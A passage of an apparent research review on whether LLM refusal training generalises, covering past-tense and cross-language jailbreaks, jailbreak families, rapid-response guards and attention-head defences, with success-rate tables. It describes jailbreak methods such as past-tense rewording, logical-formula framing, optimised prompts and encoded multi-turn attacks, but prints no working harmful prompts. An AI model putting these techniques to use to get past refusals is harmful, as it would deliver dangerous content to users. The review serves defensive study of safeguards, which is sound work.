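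Difficulty alone does not explain these results. If the new prompts were simply harder, we would expect the stronger guards to stay ahead of the weaker ones, but Qwen3Guard beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by 6 points on public prompts and trailed it by 13 on new ones. The two guards pass harmless prompts at about the same rate, so a stricter threshold in one of them is unlikely to account for much of the reversal. This suggests that Qwen3Guard had fitted something particular to the public sets, perhaps copies of the test prompts, semantic duplicates of them, or just their usual style. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were 145 new prompts and each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

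The test cannot separate these explanations because its new prompts were both unpublished and less explicit about their aim than the public ones. It also did not measure how far the new prompts were from any guard's training data. A better design would add new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones, and older published prompts that are as indirect as the new ones. If guards caught the new blunt prompts as reliably as the old blunt ones, novelty would not be the problem. If they missed them, the developers could search their training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's, to find out whether duplicates explain the high scores on public prompts.

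## Changes of tense and of language: how far refusal carries

The best-known test of refusal on reworded requests changes little more than the tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. A harmless request such as "Write a tutorial on how to bake sourdough bread" would become "How did people bake sourdough bread in the 2020s?" They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based check each judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of the models they tested, all since superseded.

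| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

GPT-4o went from 1% to 88%, or to 65% according to the Llama-3 judge. That judge is instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it contains specific details, so vague answers probably account for some of the difference. The rule-based check gave 73%, but it deserves less trust because it also flagged 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to direct requests, where the other two judges flagged 1%. The result held up when Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, reran the test on GPT-4o with their own code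 and got 83.9%.

Repetition accounts for only part of the rise, because a single rewording already succeeded for 57% of the requests. Rewording also worked better on some requests to GPT-4o than on others. If each rewording had an independent 57% chance of success, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all 100 requests, but they failed on 12. For most of the models, success rates were close to 100% on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the latter categories contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

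### What changes along with the tense

Besides changing the verb, the rewording turns an instruction into a question, and a demand for a tutorial into curiosity about what people used to do. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found the same weakness in three image generators. A past-tense rewording alone succeeded for 33.8% of requests on average, and a version that strengthened the historical framing after each refusal succeeded for 62.3%. The second version also had more attempts, but the name "past-tense attack" may overstate the role of grammar.

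Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested future-tense requests as a control. As the table shows, these succeeded less often than past-tense requests on every model, though usually far more often than direct requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest relative difference, with 5% success for the future tense and 53% for the past. They suggest that harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events may be more common in the fine-tuning data than ones about the past, or that the models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. The appendix repeats the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check how the future-tense versions were made.

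The first explanation is about coverage. They favour it in their discussion, writing that the main reason for the gap is that past-tense examples are out-of-distribution relative to the refusal data. They had no access to most of those data, so this is another assumed shift. The second explanation does not require past-tense questions to be missing from the data. A model could have seen plenty of them in post-training, nearly all harmless history, and have learned correctly that such questions usually deserve an answer.

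Users can see a summary of the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 models write before answering, and these summaries provide some evidence for the second explanation. In successful attacks, the summary often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model still answered, apparently because the reference was historical. The answers also tended to be less specific than those of other models.

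*Mood Matters* (2026) provides better evidence on coverage. It repeated a model's post-training with different safety examples, which made up about 1% of the mix. A model whose safety examples were all imperatives had high attack rates on other sentence forms. Across three of the runs, the attack rate on past-tense requests ranged from 10% to 86%, and the paper attributes most of the protection to linguistically diverse safety examples. The OOD explanation needs this kind of test, which specifies the dataset and the missing feature in advance and then changes that feature.

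Refusal still carried over between some sentence forms. Adding imperative safety examples also helped with harmful requests phrased as statements, and more varied examples brought no further gain on those requests. The runs used only example conversations, without the preference training that normally follows, so a full post-training process might spread refusal more widely. The runs show that a narrow range of sentence forms can cause the weakness, but not that it did so in GPT-4o.

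### A cheap repair

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything, and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline harmless requests about similar topics.

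| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning mix | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 5% refusals in the mix, attack success fell to 0% and over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. Zero successes in 50 requests is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as about 6%. The mixes all contained the same number of refusals and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations, with about 7,500 in the 5% mix and about 19,300 in the 2% mix.

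A few hundred identical refusals, covering 50 requests, also protected the model against 50 others, all of which it had already refused when asked directly. The model therefore can't have lacked knowledge of which acts are harmful. The fine-tuning must have added something small and general, something like "questions about how people did harmful things count too". So little training would not have been enough if the model had been unable to understand past-tense questions at all.

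Both readings from the start of the report are still open. The model may have had no refusal that applied to past-tense questions and learned one from the examples, or it may have had a weak tendency to refuse them, which the examples strengthened. The over-refusal figures help somewhat. At 5%, part of the improvement seems to be general caution, since the model also refused 22 of 100 borderline requests that it should have answered. At 2%, attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only 3, which looks much more like the model learned something specific to the past tense.

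Two controls would have made the repair more informative. One is to fine-tune on 394 refusals of direct requests in the same mixes. If this protected against past-tense questions as well, the model only needed to be more inclined to refuse and did not need examples of the new form. The other is to ask the repaired model harmless questions about history, because the over-refusal test matched the harmful requests by topic but not by tense. A model that had learned to refuse questions beginning "How did people" might have passed that test fairly well.

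This kind of repair also depends on someone finding the gap first. R2D2 had gone through adversarial training against one type of optimised jailbreak, yet past-tense jailbreaks succeeded against it more often than against any other model in the study. This was an early sign that defences trained on a few jailbreaks can fail on others.

### Newer models

By 2025 the gap had narrowed but not closed. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, included past-tense rewording as a baseline and tried it once on each of 100 requests. It succeeded for 45% of the requests on GPT-5, 61% on o3, 73% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% on average across 11 models. The rate on GPT-4o was 61%, so GPT-5 resisted the rewording somewhat better than GPT-4o did, and o3 no better. These figures are not comparable with those from 2024, because the requests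 are different and the judge counts an attempt as successful if the response contains any information that someone could plausibly misuse.

A loose judge matters especially for GPT-5. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a newer method based on whether the answer is safe, rather than whether the request is. For a model trained this way, a general historical answer without usable instructions may be what safety training was meant to produce. A judge that rewards only refusal, or little else, will count that answer as a failure even though the model handled the prompt.

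Xu and colleagues ran a second test that bears on whether models recognise these requests as harmful. They had a separate copy of the same model do nothing but rate how harmful each request's intent seemed, and blocked requests with a poor rating. On average, 75% of the past-tense requests got through, and 73% did with GPT-5 as the filter. One of GPT-5's explanations was that the request showed an academic or educational interest. The forum post discussed earlier argues that models recognise a flagrantly harmful request as bad even as they comply. Past-tense rewording seems to work mostly by making the request less flagrant, so that the model often hardly registers it as harmful.

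In some cases the judge, rather than the model, may be wrong about the request. Many people, including journalists and novelists, might ask how a past crime was committed, so the past-tense question is not quite the same request as the original. In the section's first example, a tutorial on baking and a history of baking would overlap but would be different documents. Applying the label "harmful" to the reworded request is therefore an assumption, and it is safest when the answer contains the specific instructions that the original asked for.

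No one appears to have published a past-tense test of text models released in 2026. The closest substitute is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tests persuasive rewording on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model rewords each request once, without feedback, using techniques such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case. The attack succeeded on 3.00% of requests for Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Fable 5 and 7.63% for Fable 5.1.

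Franco counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed, a much stricter standard than in the past-tense studies. The first-stage scorer alone would have put the success rates at about 5%, 1% and 11%, still far below the rates for past-tense rewording on the models of 2024 and 2025. But the attacks differed as well as the models, and progress was not steady. The newest of the three models did worst, although it also faced a newer attacking model than the other two.

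Other ordinary changes can have the same effect as a change of tense. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* that safety-trained models can answer natural questions close in meaning to ones they refuse, even when nobody designed the questions to get past a refusal.

### Refusals among near-paraphrases

If refusal depends on wording, we should also see models refuse some paraphrases of a harmless request and answer others. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan tested this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (December 2025). They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and generated paraphrases of each. They kept a paraphrase only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original and its characters did not overlap too much. This gave them a set of about 10,000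 prompts, all of which a model should answer.

Counting refusals gives the usual over-refusal rate. Anonto and colleagues wanted to know in addition whether the refusals are consistent with the answers around them. For each refused prompt $r$ they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, $N_5(r)$, and computed

$$CI(r) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a \in N_5(r)} \left(0.4\, D(a,r) + 0.1\, P(a,r) + 0.5\, \Delta(a,r)\right)$$

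Here $D$ is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens, $P$ the average difference in the probabilities the model gives those tokens, and $\Delta$ the difference in perplexity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They call a refusal confused if $CI(r)$ is at least 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals counted as confused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.13% |
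| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.40% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but about 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as confused by this measure, and almost none of Qwen's did. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is far more consistent about which prompts it refuses.

The conclusion may be right, but the formula is an odd way to reach it. All three terms grow as the model processes the refused and the answered prompt more differently, so a refusal gets a low score when the model processed its answered neighbours almost identically to the refused prompt. One could argue that this is the greater contradiction. The neighbours can also come from anywhere in the set, not only from paraphrases of the same original. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers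 some members and refuses others.

Risky-sounding words seem to have mattered more to Mistral 7B's refusals than how many characters a paraphrase shared with its original. This fits the finding that some requests were still refused after a change of tense because they contained telltale words. Among paraphrases close in meaning to their originals, the model refused 4.2% of those that sounded low in risk and shared many characters with the original, and 6.4% of those that sounded equally low in risk but shared few. The second group had only 171 prompts and about 11 refusals, so this difference could easily be chance. Among paraphrases that shared few characters and contained risky-sounding words, the rate was 9.8%.

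The study tested only harmless prompts, so it shows that small changes of wording can make a model refuse a harmless request, but not that they can make it answer a harmful one. Still, this instability gives little reason for confidence that the model would consistently refuse harmful requests when they are reworded.

### Refusal in other languages

Early evidence suggested that refusal often holds when a request is translated, even though translation changes the wording far more than a new tense does. If refusal simply faded with distance in wording, it should fail badly in translation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two 2024 studies, by Dang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which found that preference tuning in English (training on pairs of better and worse answers) also improves a model's behaviour in other languages. Li and colleagues' title refers to reducing toxicity, which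 is related to refusing harmful requests but not the same.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) reported a broader test that November in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They put harmful requests to six models in ten languages, which they classed as high-resource (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), medium-resource (Arabic, Turkish and Korean) or low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu), based on how much text and other resources exist for each.

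Atil and colleagues made each request plainly and with two kinds of jailbreak. One rewrites the request as a logical formula, and the other surrounds it with instructions and text optimised to prevent a refusal. The table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4o judge called unsafe, averaged separately over the four high-resource and the three low-resource languages. The averages are calculated from their results on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

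| Model | Plain, high | Plain, low | Logical, high | Logical, low | Optimised, high | Optimised, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 5.8 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 21.4 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 49.7 | 64.5 | 37.5 | 92.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8 | 30.2 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
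| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.1 | 36.3 | 69.5 | 27.2 | 94.9 | 72.0 |

On plain requests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave few unsafe answers in any language. GPT-4o's highest rate was 8.0%, in Bengali, and Sonnet 4's was 6.0%, in both English and Swahili. These low rates could mean that safety training transferred across languages, or that the models had safety training in many languages. Neither company publishes its safety data. The open models did much worse in the low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 6.0% in English to 54.0% in Bengali. It still avoided unsafe answers to nearly half of the Bengali requests, so some of the safety training probably carried over.

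It is hard to tell how much refusal carried over, because Atil and colleagues labelled incoherent or irrelevant replies "invalid" and left them out of the unsafe rates. These replies are neither harmful nor refusals, and models presumably produce more of them in languages they know poorly, so a low unsafe rate in Telugu is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate in German. The judge may also be less reliable in some languages. Native speakers checked samples in nine of the ten languages and agreed reasonably well, but the researchers had not found an annotator for Swahili.

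Atil and colleagues report that jailbreaks tend to reverse this order. English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for logical formulas. They suggest that models understand unusual prompts better in languages they know well, but that they haven't been trained equally well to refuse them. Similarly, in *Jailbroken*, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom complied with encoded requests because it could not follow the encoding.

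The averages in the table suggest that the reversal depends on the model. Of the 12 combinations of model and jailbreak, seven had lower unsafe rates in the low-resource languages, and all seven involved the open models. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, both jailbreaks were at least slightly more successful in the low-resource languages, and for GPT-4o the optimised prompt was more than twice as successful. One plausible explanation is that a jailbreak works only if the model understands it. The smaller models often failed to understand the jailbreaks in Telugu or Swahili, whereas GPT-4o understood them and was less likely to refuse in those languages.

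Group averages also hide large differences between languages. With the optimised prompt, Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but 45.0% of its answers were unsafe in Chinese, 44.0% in Turkish and 13.0% in Bengali. That order does not match the amount of text available in each language.

The defences also varied in effect. One, which needs no retraining, adds an instruction for the model to check itself. On Sonnet 4 it removed 94% to 100% of the unsafe answers to the optimised prompt in each of the nine languages that had any. For GPT-4o in Bengali it reduced them from 82% to about 25%. In these cases the model could respond safely in the language but had not done so without the reminder. On Qwen2.5 7B the same instruction barely changed the unsafe rate for the optimised prompt in English, and it more than doubled the rate for plain English requests, from 11.5% to about 27.5%. Atil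 and colleagues suspect that the model is too poor at following instructions to benefit.

The other defence is a small classifier that reads only the model's answer, and a new kind of prompt did little to hinder it. Atil and colleagues trained it only on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests. One version then caught 96% of the undesirable answers that the six models gave to the logical jailbreak, which was absent from its training data. It also caught 89% of the undesirable answers that the other five models gave to plain requests, but only 55% of the answers it flagged there were undesirable, compared with 79% for the jailbreak. Much of that difference may arise because undesirable answers are rarer when the requests are plain, which lowers the share of correct flags even for an equally good classifier.

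### Which distance orders the results

How much a request's wording changes is a poor guide to whether refusal carries over. By the trigram measure from earlier, the past-tense question about sourdough shares one of its seven three-word runs with the original request, which gives it a surface novelty of 0.86. A Swahili translation would share none and score 1. Yet GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5.5% of plain requests in Swahili and to 57% of past-tense requests in English on a single attempt. The two studies used different requests and judges, but this could hardly explain a tenfold difference. Trigrams can't rank the languages either, since German and Swahili translations both share almost nothing with English training data. Relatedly, novelty detectors raise false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations.

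Even within English, the strangeness of a prompt did not reliably predict whether it would get past a model's refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested strings of near-gibberish, optimised on another model to break its refusals. These succeeded for 1% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 65% for the past tense under the same judge. One likely reason is that such strings were already well known, so safety training may already have covered them even though they looked nothing like normal text. But across ten models and 30 jailbreaks, Fang and colleagues found that rewording was the least successful class of attack, at 39.3% on average, and putting requests into code or other structured formats was the most successful, at 66.0%.

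Embedding distance might be a better measure, but none of these studies measured it for the prompts in question. Atil and colleagues embedded the models' answers, not the requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal carries over between languages because a model represents the same concept similarly in each, while the past and present tense need distinct representations. But a model must also represent the language of the prompt, or it could not reply in the same one. The representations of translations and past-tense questions must therefore both differ from that of the original in some respects and match it in others. Whether refusal carries over would depend on whether the difference affects the features that trigger refusal, and a single distance over the whole vector may not capture that.

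Differences in the amount of pretraining data could explain part of the evidence. When the four open models receive plain requests, their safety differs clearly between high- and low-resource languages. Atil and colleagues also found a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of unsafe answers in that language. That figure pools six models, so it may partly reflect more capable models being safer in every language. A shortage of pretraining data can't explain the tense result, because any large corpus of web text contains many English questions and statements about the past.

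When a request's tense is changed, the best predictor of whether it gets past refusal seems to be how innocent it sounds. Questions about the past got through more often than questions about the future, and requests without telltale words more often than requests with them. When Xu and colleagues asked models to rate the intent, the models let most past-tense requests through. These results don't measure distance from the training data. A past-tense question can be close to thousands of harmless questions that post-training taught the model to answer, and the model may answer it because of that resemblance.

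## From known jailbreak families to new ones

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could repair the past-tense weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had already found it. Developers also want protection against jailbreaks nobody has found yet. To test for this, researchers group jailbreaks that share a strategy into families, train a defence on some of the attacks and test it on others. They commonly call the held-out attacks "out-of-distribution", but what they leave out of training varies a great deal between studies.

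### Three kinds of held-out test

In one jailbreak family, the attacker puts a request inside an unfinished document and asks the model to complete it. Suppose a developer has trained a defence on unfinished tables. The easiest test uses another unfinished table with a different request, which is a new prompt from a known family. A harder test uses an unfinished letter, which is an altered version of the same family. The hardest test uses a family held out of training, such as long conversations in which the attacker works up to the request a little at a time.

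A defence could pass the easiest test by detecting the table's layout. To block the attack written as a letter, it has to respond to something broader, such as the request itself. If it also blocks the attack made through conversation, what it learned does not depend on the attack using a document.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a variant of a known family or as a new family depends on how broadly the families are defined. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model, into seven families. One of them, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 696 dialogues (51%). A new kind of story within that family might be harder to defend against than an entire narrower family.

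*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tries to make the boundaries less arbitrary. It classifies attacks by mechanism on three levels (family, category and leaf), with fixed rules for assigning each attack. A study using this scheme could state which level it held out. The benchmark covers at least one leaf in each of eight categories. Its attacks are not disclosed, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but outsiders can't check how closely the attacks resemble anything in a model's training data.

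### One example of each attack

Attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of their release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some jailbreaks would get through. They asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after observing one or a few examples, instead of looking for a defence that would stop every attack.

One benchmark has six automated attack strategies, each in a known form and an altered form. The researchers who built it chose the alterations themselves to imitate attackers who adapt an existing method.

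| Strategy | What changes in the altered form |
|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the prompt until it works | Some words are translated, misspelled or broken up |
| A document to complete contains the request | The type of document |
| The prompt instructs the model to follow different rules | A further instruction about how to begin the reply |
| A long series of examples shows a model complying | The number of examples |
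| A conversation approaches the request gradually | The user's messages are in code |
| The request is in code | The code |

These changes differ greatly in size. Adding more examples of the same kind leaves the rest of the prompt mostly unchanged, while a new code can change every word.

The defences depend on a step that Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They gave one successful jailbreak to Llama 3.1 70B and had it summarise the strategy, then write similar prompts for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy and trained on the results, including some poor imitations that had lost the original request.

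They used the resulting prompts, together with harmless ones from real chats, in five defences:

- A language model writes text patterns (regular expressions) that match the jailbreaks but not a set of harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of jailbreaks from those of harmless prompts.
- The developer fine-tunes a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on both kinds of prompt.
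- The same guard, without retraining, receives the five most similar known jailbreaks as examples.
- A language model writes a reminder to add to the user's prompt before the main model answers it.

The fine-tuned guard did best. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on the known forms and 93.6% on the altered ones across three target models. The remaining share of the original success rate was therefore about 16 times as large for the altered forms (6.4%) as for the known ones (0.4%).

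Peng and colleagues call the altered forms out-of-distribution, but in the terms used here they ran only the first two tests. The guard's training data included examples of all six strategies, and they never trained it on five and tested it on the sixth. The results show how much training on one example of a strategy can protect against other forms of it, which is useful to a developer who has just discovered an attack. They don't show how well the guard would block a strategy that the developer hasn't yet discovered.

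The comparison between defences matters more for what "out-of-distribution" means. On the known forms, the regular expressions were among the strongest defences. Both they and the fine-tuned guard cut attack success more than fifteenfold after one example. On the altered forms, the regular expressions and the embedding classifier lost considerably more effectiveness than the guard did. The reminder sometimes worked better on the altered forms than on the known ones.

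All five defences faced the same altered prompts, made from the same originals, so any distance calculated from the prompts alone would be the same for each. Yet their losses differed. A regular expression depends on particular strings, so a small change of wording can defeat it. The embedding classifier can use only the distinctions its embedding model makes, and Peng and colleagues used a small general-purpose model. Fine-tuning can change the guard's own features, and the guard had already learned a good deal about harmful requests. How near a new prompt is to the training data therefore depends partly on what the learner learned from that data.

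Variety in the training data also helped. When the researchers trained the guard on copies of the single observed example, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over known and altered forms. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated examples to keep the training sets the same size, so the amount of training doesn't explain the drop.

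The guard increased over-refusal only slightly, though the test probably understates the increase. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to preserve the original refusal rate on their training data, and they took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They acknowledge that the guard may have adapted to that source.

### New attacks from old parts

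Rapid response can begin only after a new jailbreak has been reported. If new jailbreaks were built from parts of old ones, developers could train on those parts in advance. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks".

Researchers used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 papers on jailbreaks published between November 2022 and November 2024. A skill is a short description of something an attack does, such as presenting a request as academic research. Because the same skill often appears in several papers under different names, the researchers compressed the list into a "jailbreak dictionary" of about 397 basic skills, or primitives.

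Dictionary learning, in its standard form, represents each item as a vector $x_i$ and looks for a set of building blocks, the columns of a matrix $D$, from which a few at a time are enough to reconstruct every item:

$$\min_{D,\,a_1,\dots,a_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i \rVert_1$$

The vector $a_i$ contains the weight of each building block in item $i$. The first sum penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. To explain a new item, one keeps $D$ fixed and solves only for the item's weights.

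Suppose there are two building blocks, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new item (2, 1, 0) is exactly two parts of the first plus one part of the second. But no combination of the two can even partly reproduce (0, 0, 1), because both have zero in the third position. If new jailbreaks kept resembling (0, 0, 1), a dictionary of skills from older attacks would represent them poorly.

Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tested it on later ones. The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* gives a compression of about 35 times, which presumably counts only the skills from before the cutoff, since 16,901 divided by 397 is nearer 43. On average, five to seven primitives were enough to reconstruct a skill from a later attack. The researchers also scored how well these primitives explained each later skill, apparently out of five. The score rose as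 the dictionary covered more attacks and levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They interpret the plateau as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes building jailbreaks for testing, notes that a jailbreak usually combines several techniques. It distinguishes core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone, from augmentations, which only strengthen them. So jailbreak builders surely recombine techniques a good deal.

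The stronger claim, that later attacks contain little that is new, is harder to establish. Almost anything can be described as a recombination if the description is general enough. Many jailbreaks give a reason for a request, assign a role or specify a format, but so do ordinary instructions to a colleague. There are about five trillion ways to choose six of the 397 primitives, before assigning any weights, so a tolerable match for a new skill may not be hard to find.

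The number of primitives needed also supports the hypothesis less than it first appears to. A single skill takes five to seven on average, and an attack can involve several skills. If later attacks simply reused earlier skills, one or two primitives should often be enough. A skill that takes six may be a familiar combination, or it may be something new that the dictionary can only approximate.

Several controls could separate these possibilities. The pipeline could extract "skills" from harmless text, such as sales letters or exam questions, and try to explain them with the same dictionary. If they also scored around 4.3, the score would mostly reflect how general the primitives are. Another control would replace the best-matching primitives with random ones and measure how far the rating fell. A third would build the dictionary from the later papers and use it to explain the earlier ones.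 Roughly equal scores in both directions would mean that the papers share a vocabulary, but wouldn't show that later attacks derive from earlier ones. The project page, which summarises the study, mentions none of these controls.

The plateau also has more than one explanation. A rating that can't exceed five has little room to rise above 4.4, and a judge that rarely gives the top rating would produce a plateau whatever the attacks were like. The plateau could also mean that a small part of each new attack remains unexplained however many earlier attacks are added, which is almost the opposite of the researchers' interpretation. The test period is also short, since the papers end in November 2024, about three months after the cutoff. Some of the later attacks were probably in development while the earlier papers were coming out.

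Results from training models on the primitives are better evidence, because they measure behaviour rather than descriptions. Dabas and colleagues generated prompts from varied combinations of primitives and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B on them. They report that this made the models much more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, with little over-refusal. A trained open model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families at a similar rate of over-refusal. They also found that the number of skills covered mattered, not just the amount of data.

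Another of their findings complicates the hypothesis. Training on simple combinations protected against simple attacks, but protecting against more elaborate attacks required training on deeper combinations. If a model could combine defences against the separate parts by itself, training on the parts would have been enough. A combination that is familiar to someone who has read the literature can therefore still be new to the model.

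Two of the same researchers later questioned lists of skills written in human language. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) instead derive skills from a model's internal activations, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. In experiments on mathematics, these directions differed between Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, even on the same data. In safety training, jailbreak families with quite different wording produced substantially overlapping activations. With only a small amount of training, choosing examples to cover the main directions also worked better than choosing them for varied wording.

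This is evidence that counting textually distinct families overstates how much a model has to learn. But Kang and colleagues measured the activations just before the model writes its first token, because that is largely when it complies or refuses. Two jailbreaks that work in different ways might overlap there simply because both lead to compliance.

### Training on plain requests alone

When training on old attacks protects against new ones, the attacks in the training data may not be the reason. In *AttentionSwitch* (November 2026), Obidov, Yu and colleagues trained one version of their defence on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak in them, and it worked almost as well as a version trained on three types of attack.

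Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. If $o$ is a head's output at some token of the prompt, the method replaces it with $\alpha o$, where

$$\alpha = \exp\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{q^\top w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the head's query vector, scaled to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of entries in it. The query vector helps determine which tokens the head draws on. Training sets only $w$ and $b$ for each head, and which 20% of the heads to adjust. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ lies between 1/5 and 5. The method can therefore weaken or strengthen a head's output but cannot change its direction. It adds on the order of 10,000 parameters to models with billions.

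The researchers used 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and paired each harmful prompt with a refusal in the undefended model's own wording. They tested five open models, none of them recent, on 2,115 harmful prompts, which consisted of plain requests and eight types of jailbreak. A guard model classified each answer by whether it rejected the request. The table gives average rejection rates in percent, calculated from the results for each model.

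| Type of test prompt | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90.4 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 | 88.7 |
| Six types of optimised text | 74.1 | 96.7 | 98.1 |
| Prompts refined by an attacking model | 48.9 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| All nine types | 71.2 | 96.4 | 96.6 |

The three types in the last column were plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and one kind of optimised text, with five examples of each. The version trained on all three rejected fewer hand-written jailbreaks than the version trained only on plain requests. Each version came from a single small training run, so the difference may not replicate. Still, the results give no sign that the model needed examples of a jailbreak family to resist it.

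The overall figures make the defence look more impressive than it is. Without it, the models already rejected between 43% and 87% of the harmful prompts, so it could improve only on the rest. Six of the nine types are also variations on one idea, searching for text that makes the model comply. One of the six extends the type used in training. Peng and colleagues might well have called it an altered version, but Obidov and colleagues count it as an unseen family. For the version trained on plain requests, the clearest unseen families are the hand-written jailbreaks and those refined by an attacking model, where the gains were large, at 37 and 45 points.

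With the defence, the models still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 99.1% before, and over-refusal on harmless prompts with alarming words rose from 8.6% to 10.3%. Other methods in the same study show why scores on unseen attack families need to be read alongside results on harmless prompts. After one kind of fine-tuning on the 30 prompts, OpenChat-3.5 rejected 99.95% of the attacks, including six types absent from its training, but gave a helpful answer to only 1.2% of harmless prompts.

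The past-tense repair lacked a control of this kind. For these models and attacks, training on direct requests did protect against disguised ones. In the most striking case, Vicuna-13B rejected 99.6% of plain requests before training but only 47.2% of those refined by an attacking model. Training on fifteen examples of rejecting plain requests, which it already did almost every time, raised the second figure to 99.1%.

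Those examples can't have taught Vicuna what the new jailbreaks look like. More plausibly, the training strengthened a connection between harmful content and refusal that the model already had but the jailbreaks had failed to trigger. Two further runs also support this. Training on hand-written jailbreaks alone gave an average rejection rate of 98.3%, and training on optimised text alone gave 97.2%. Whichever type of harmful prompt the researchers trained on, protection extended to all the others.

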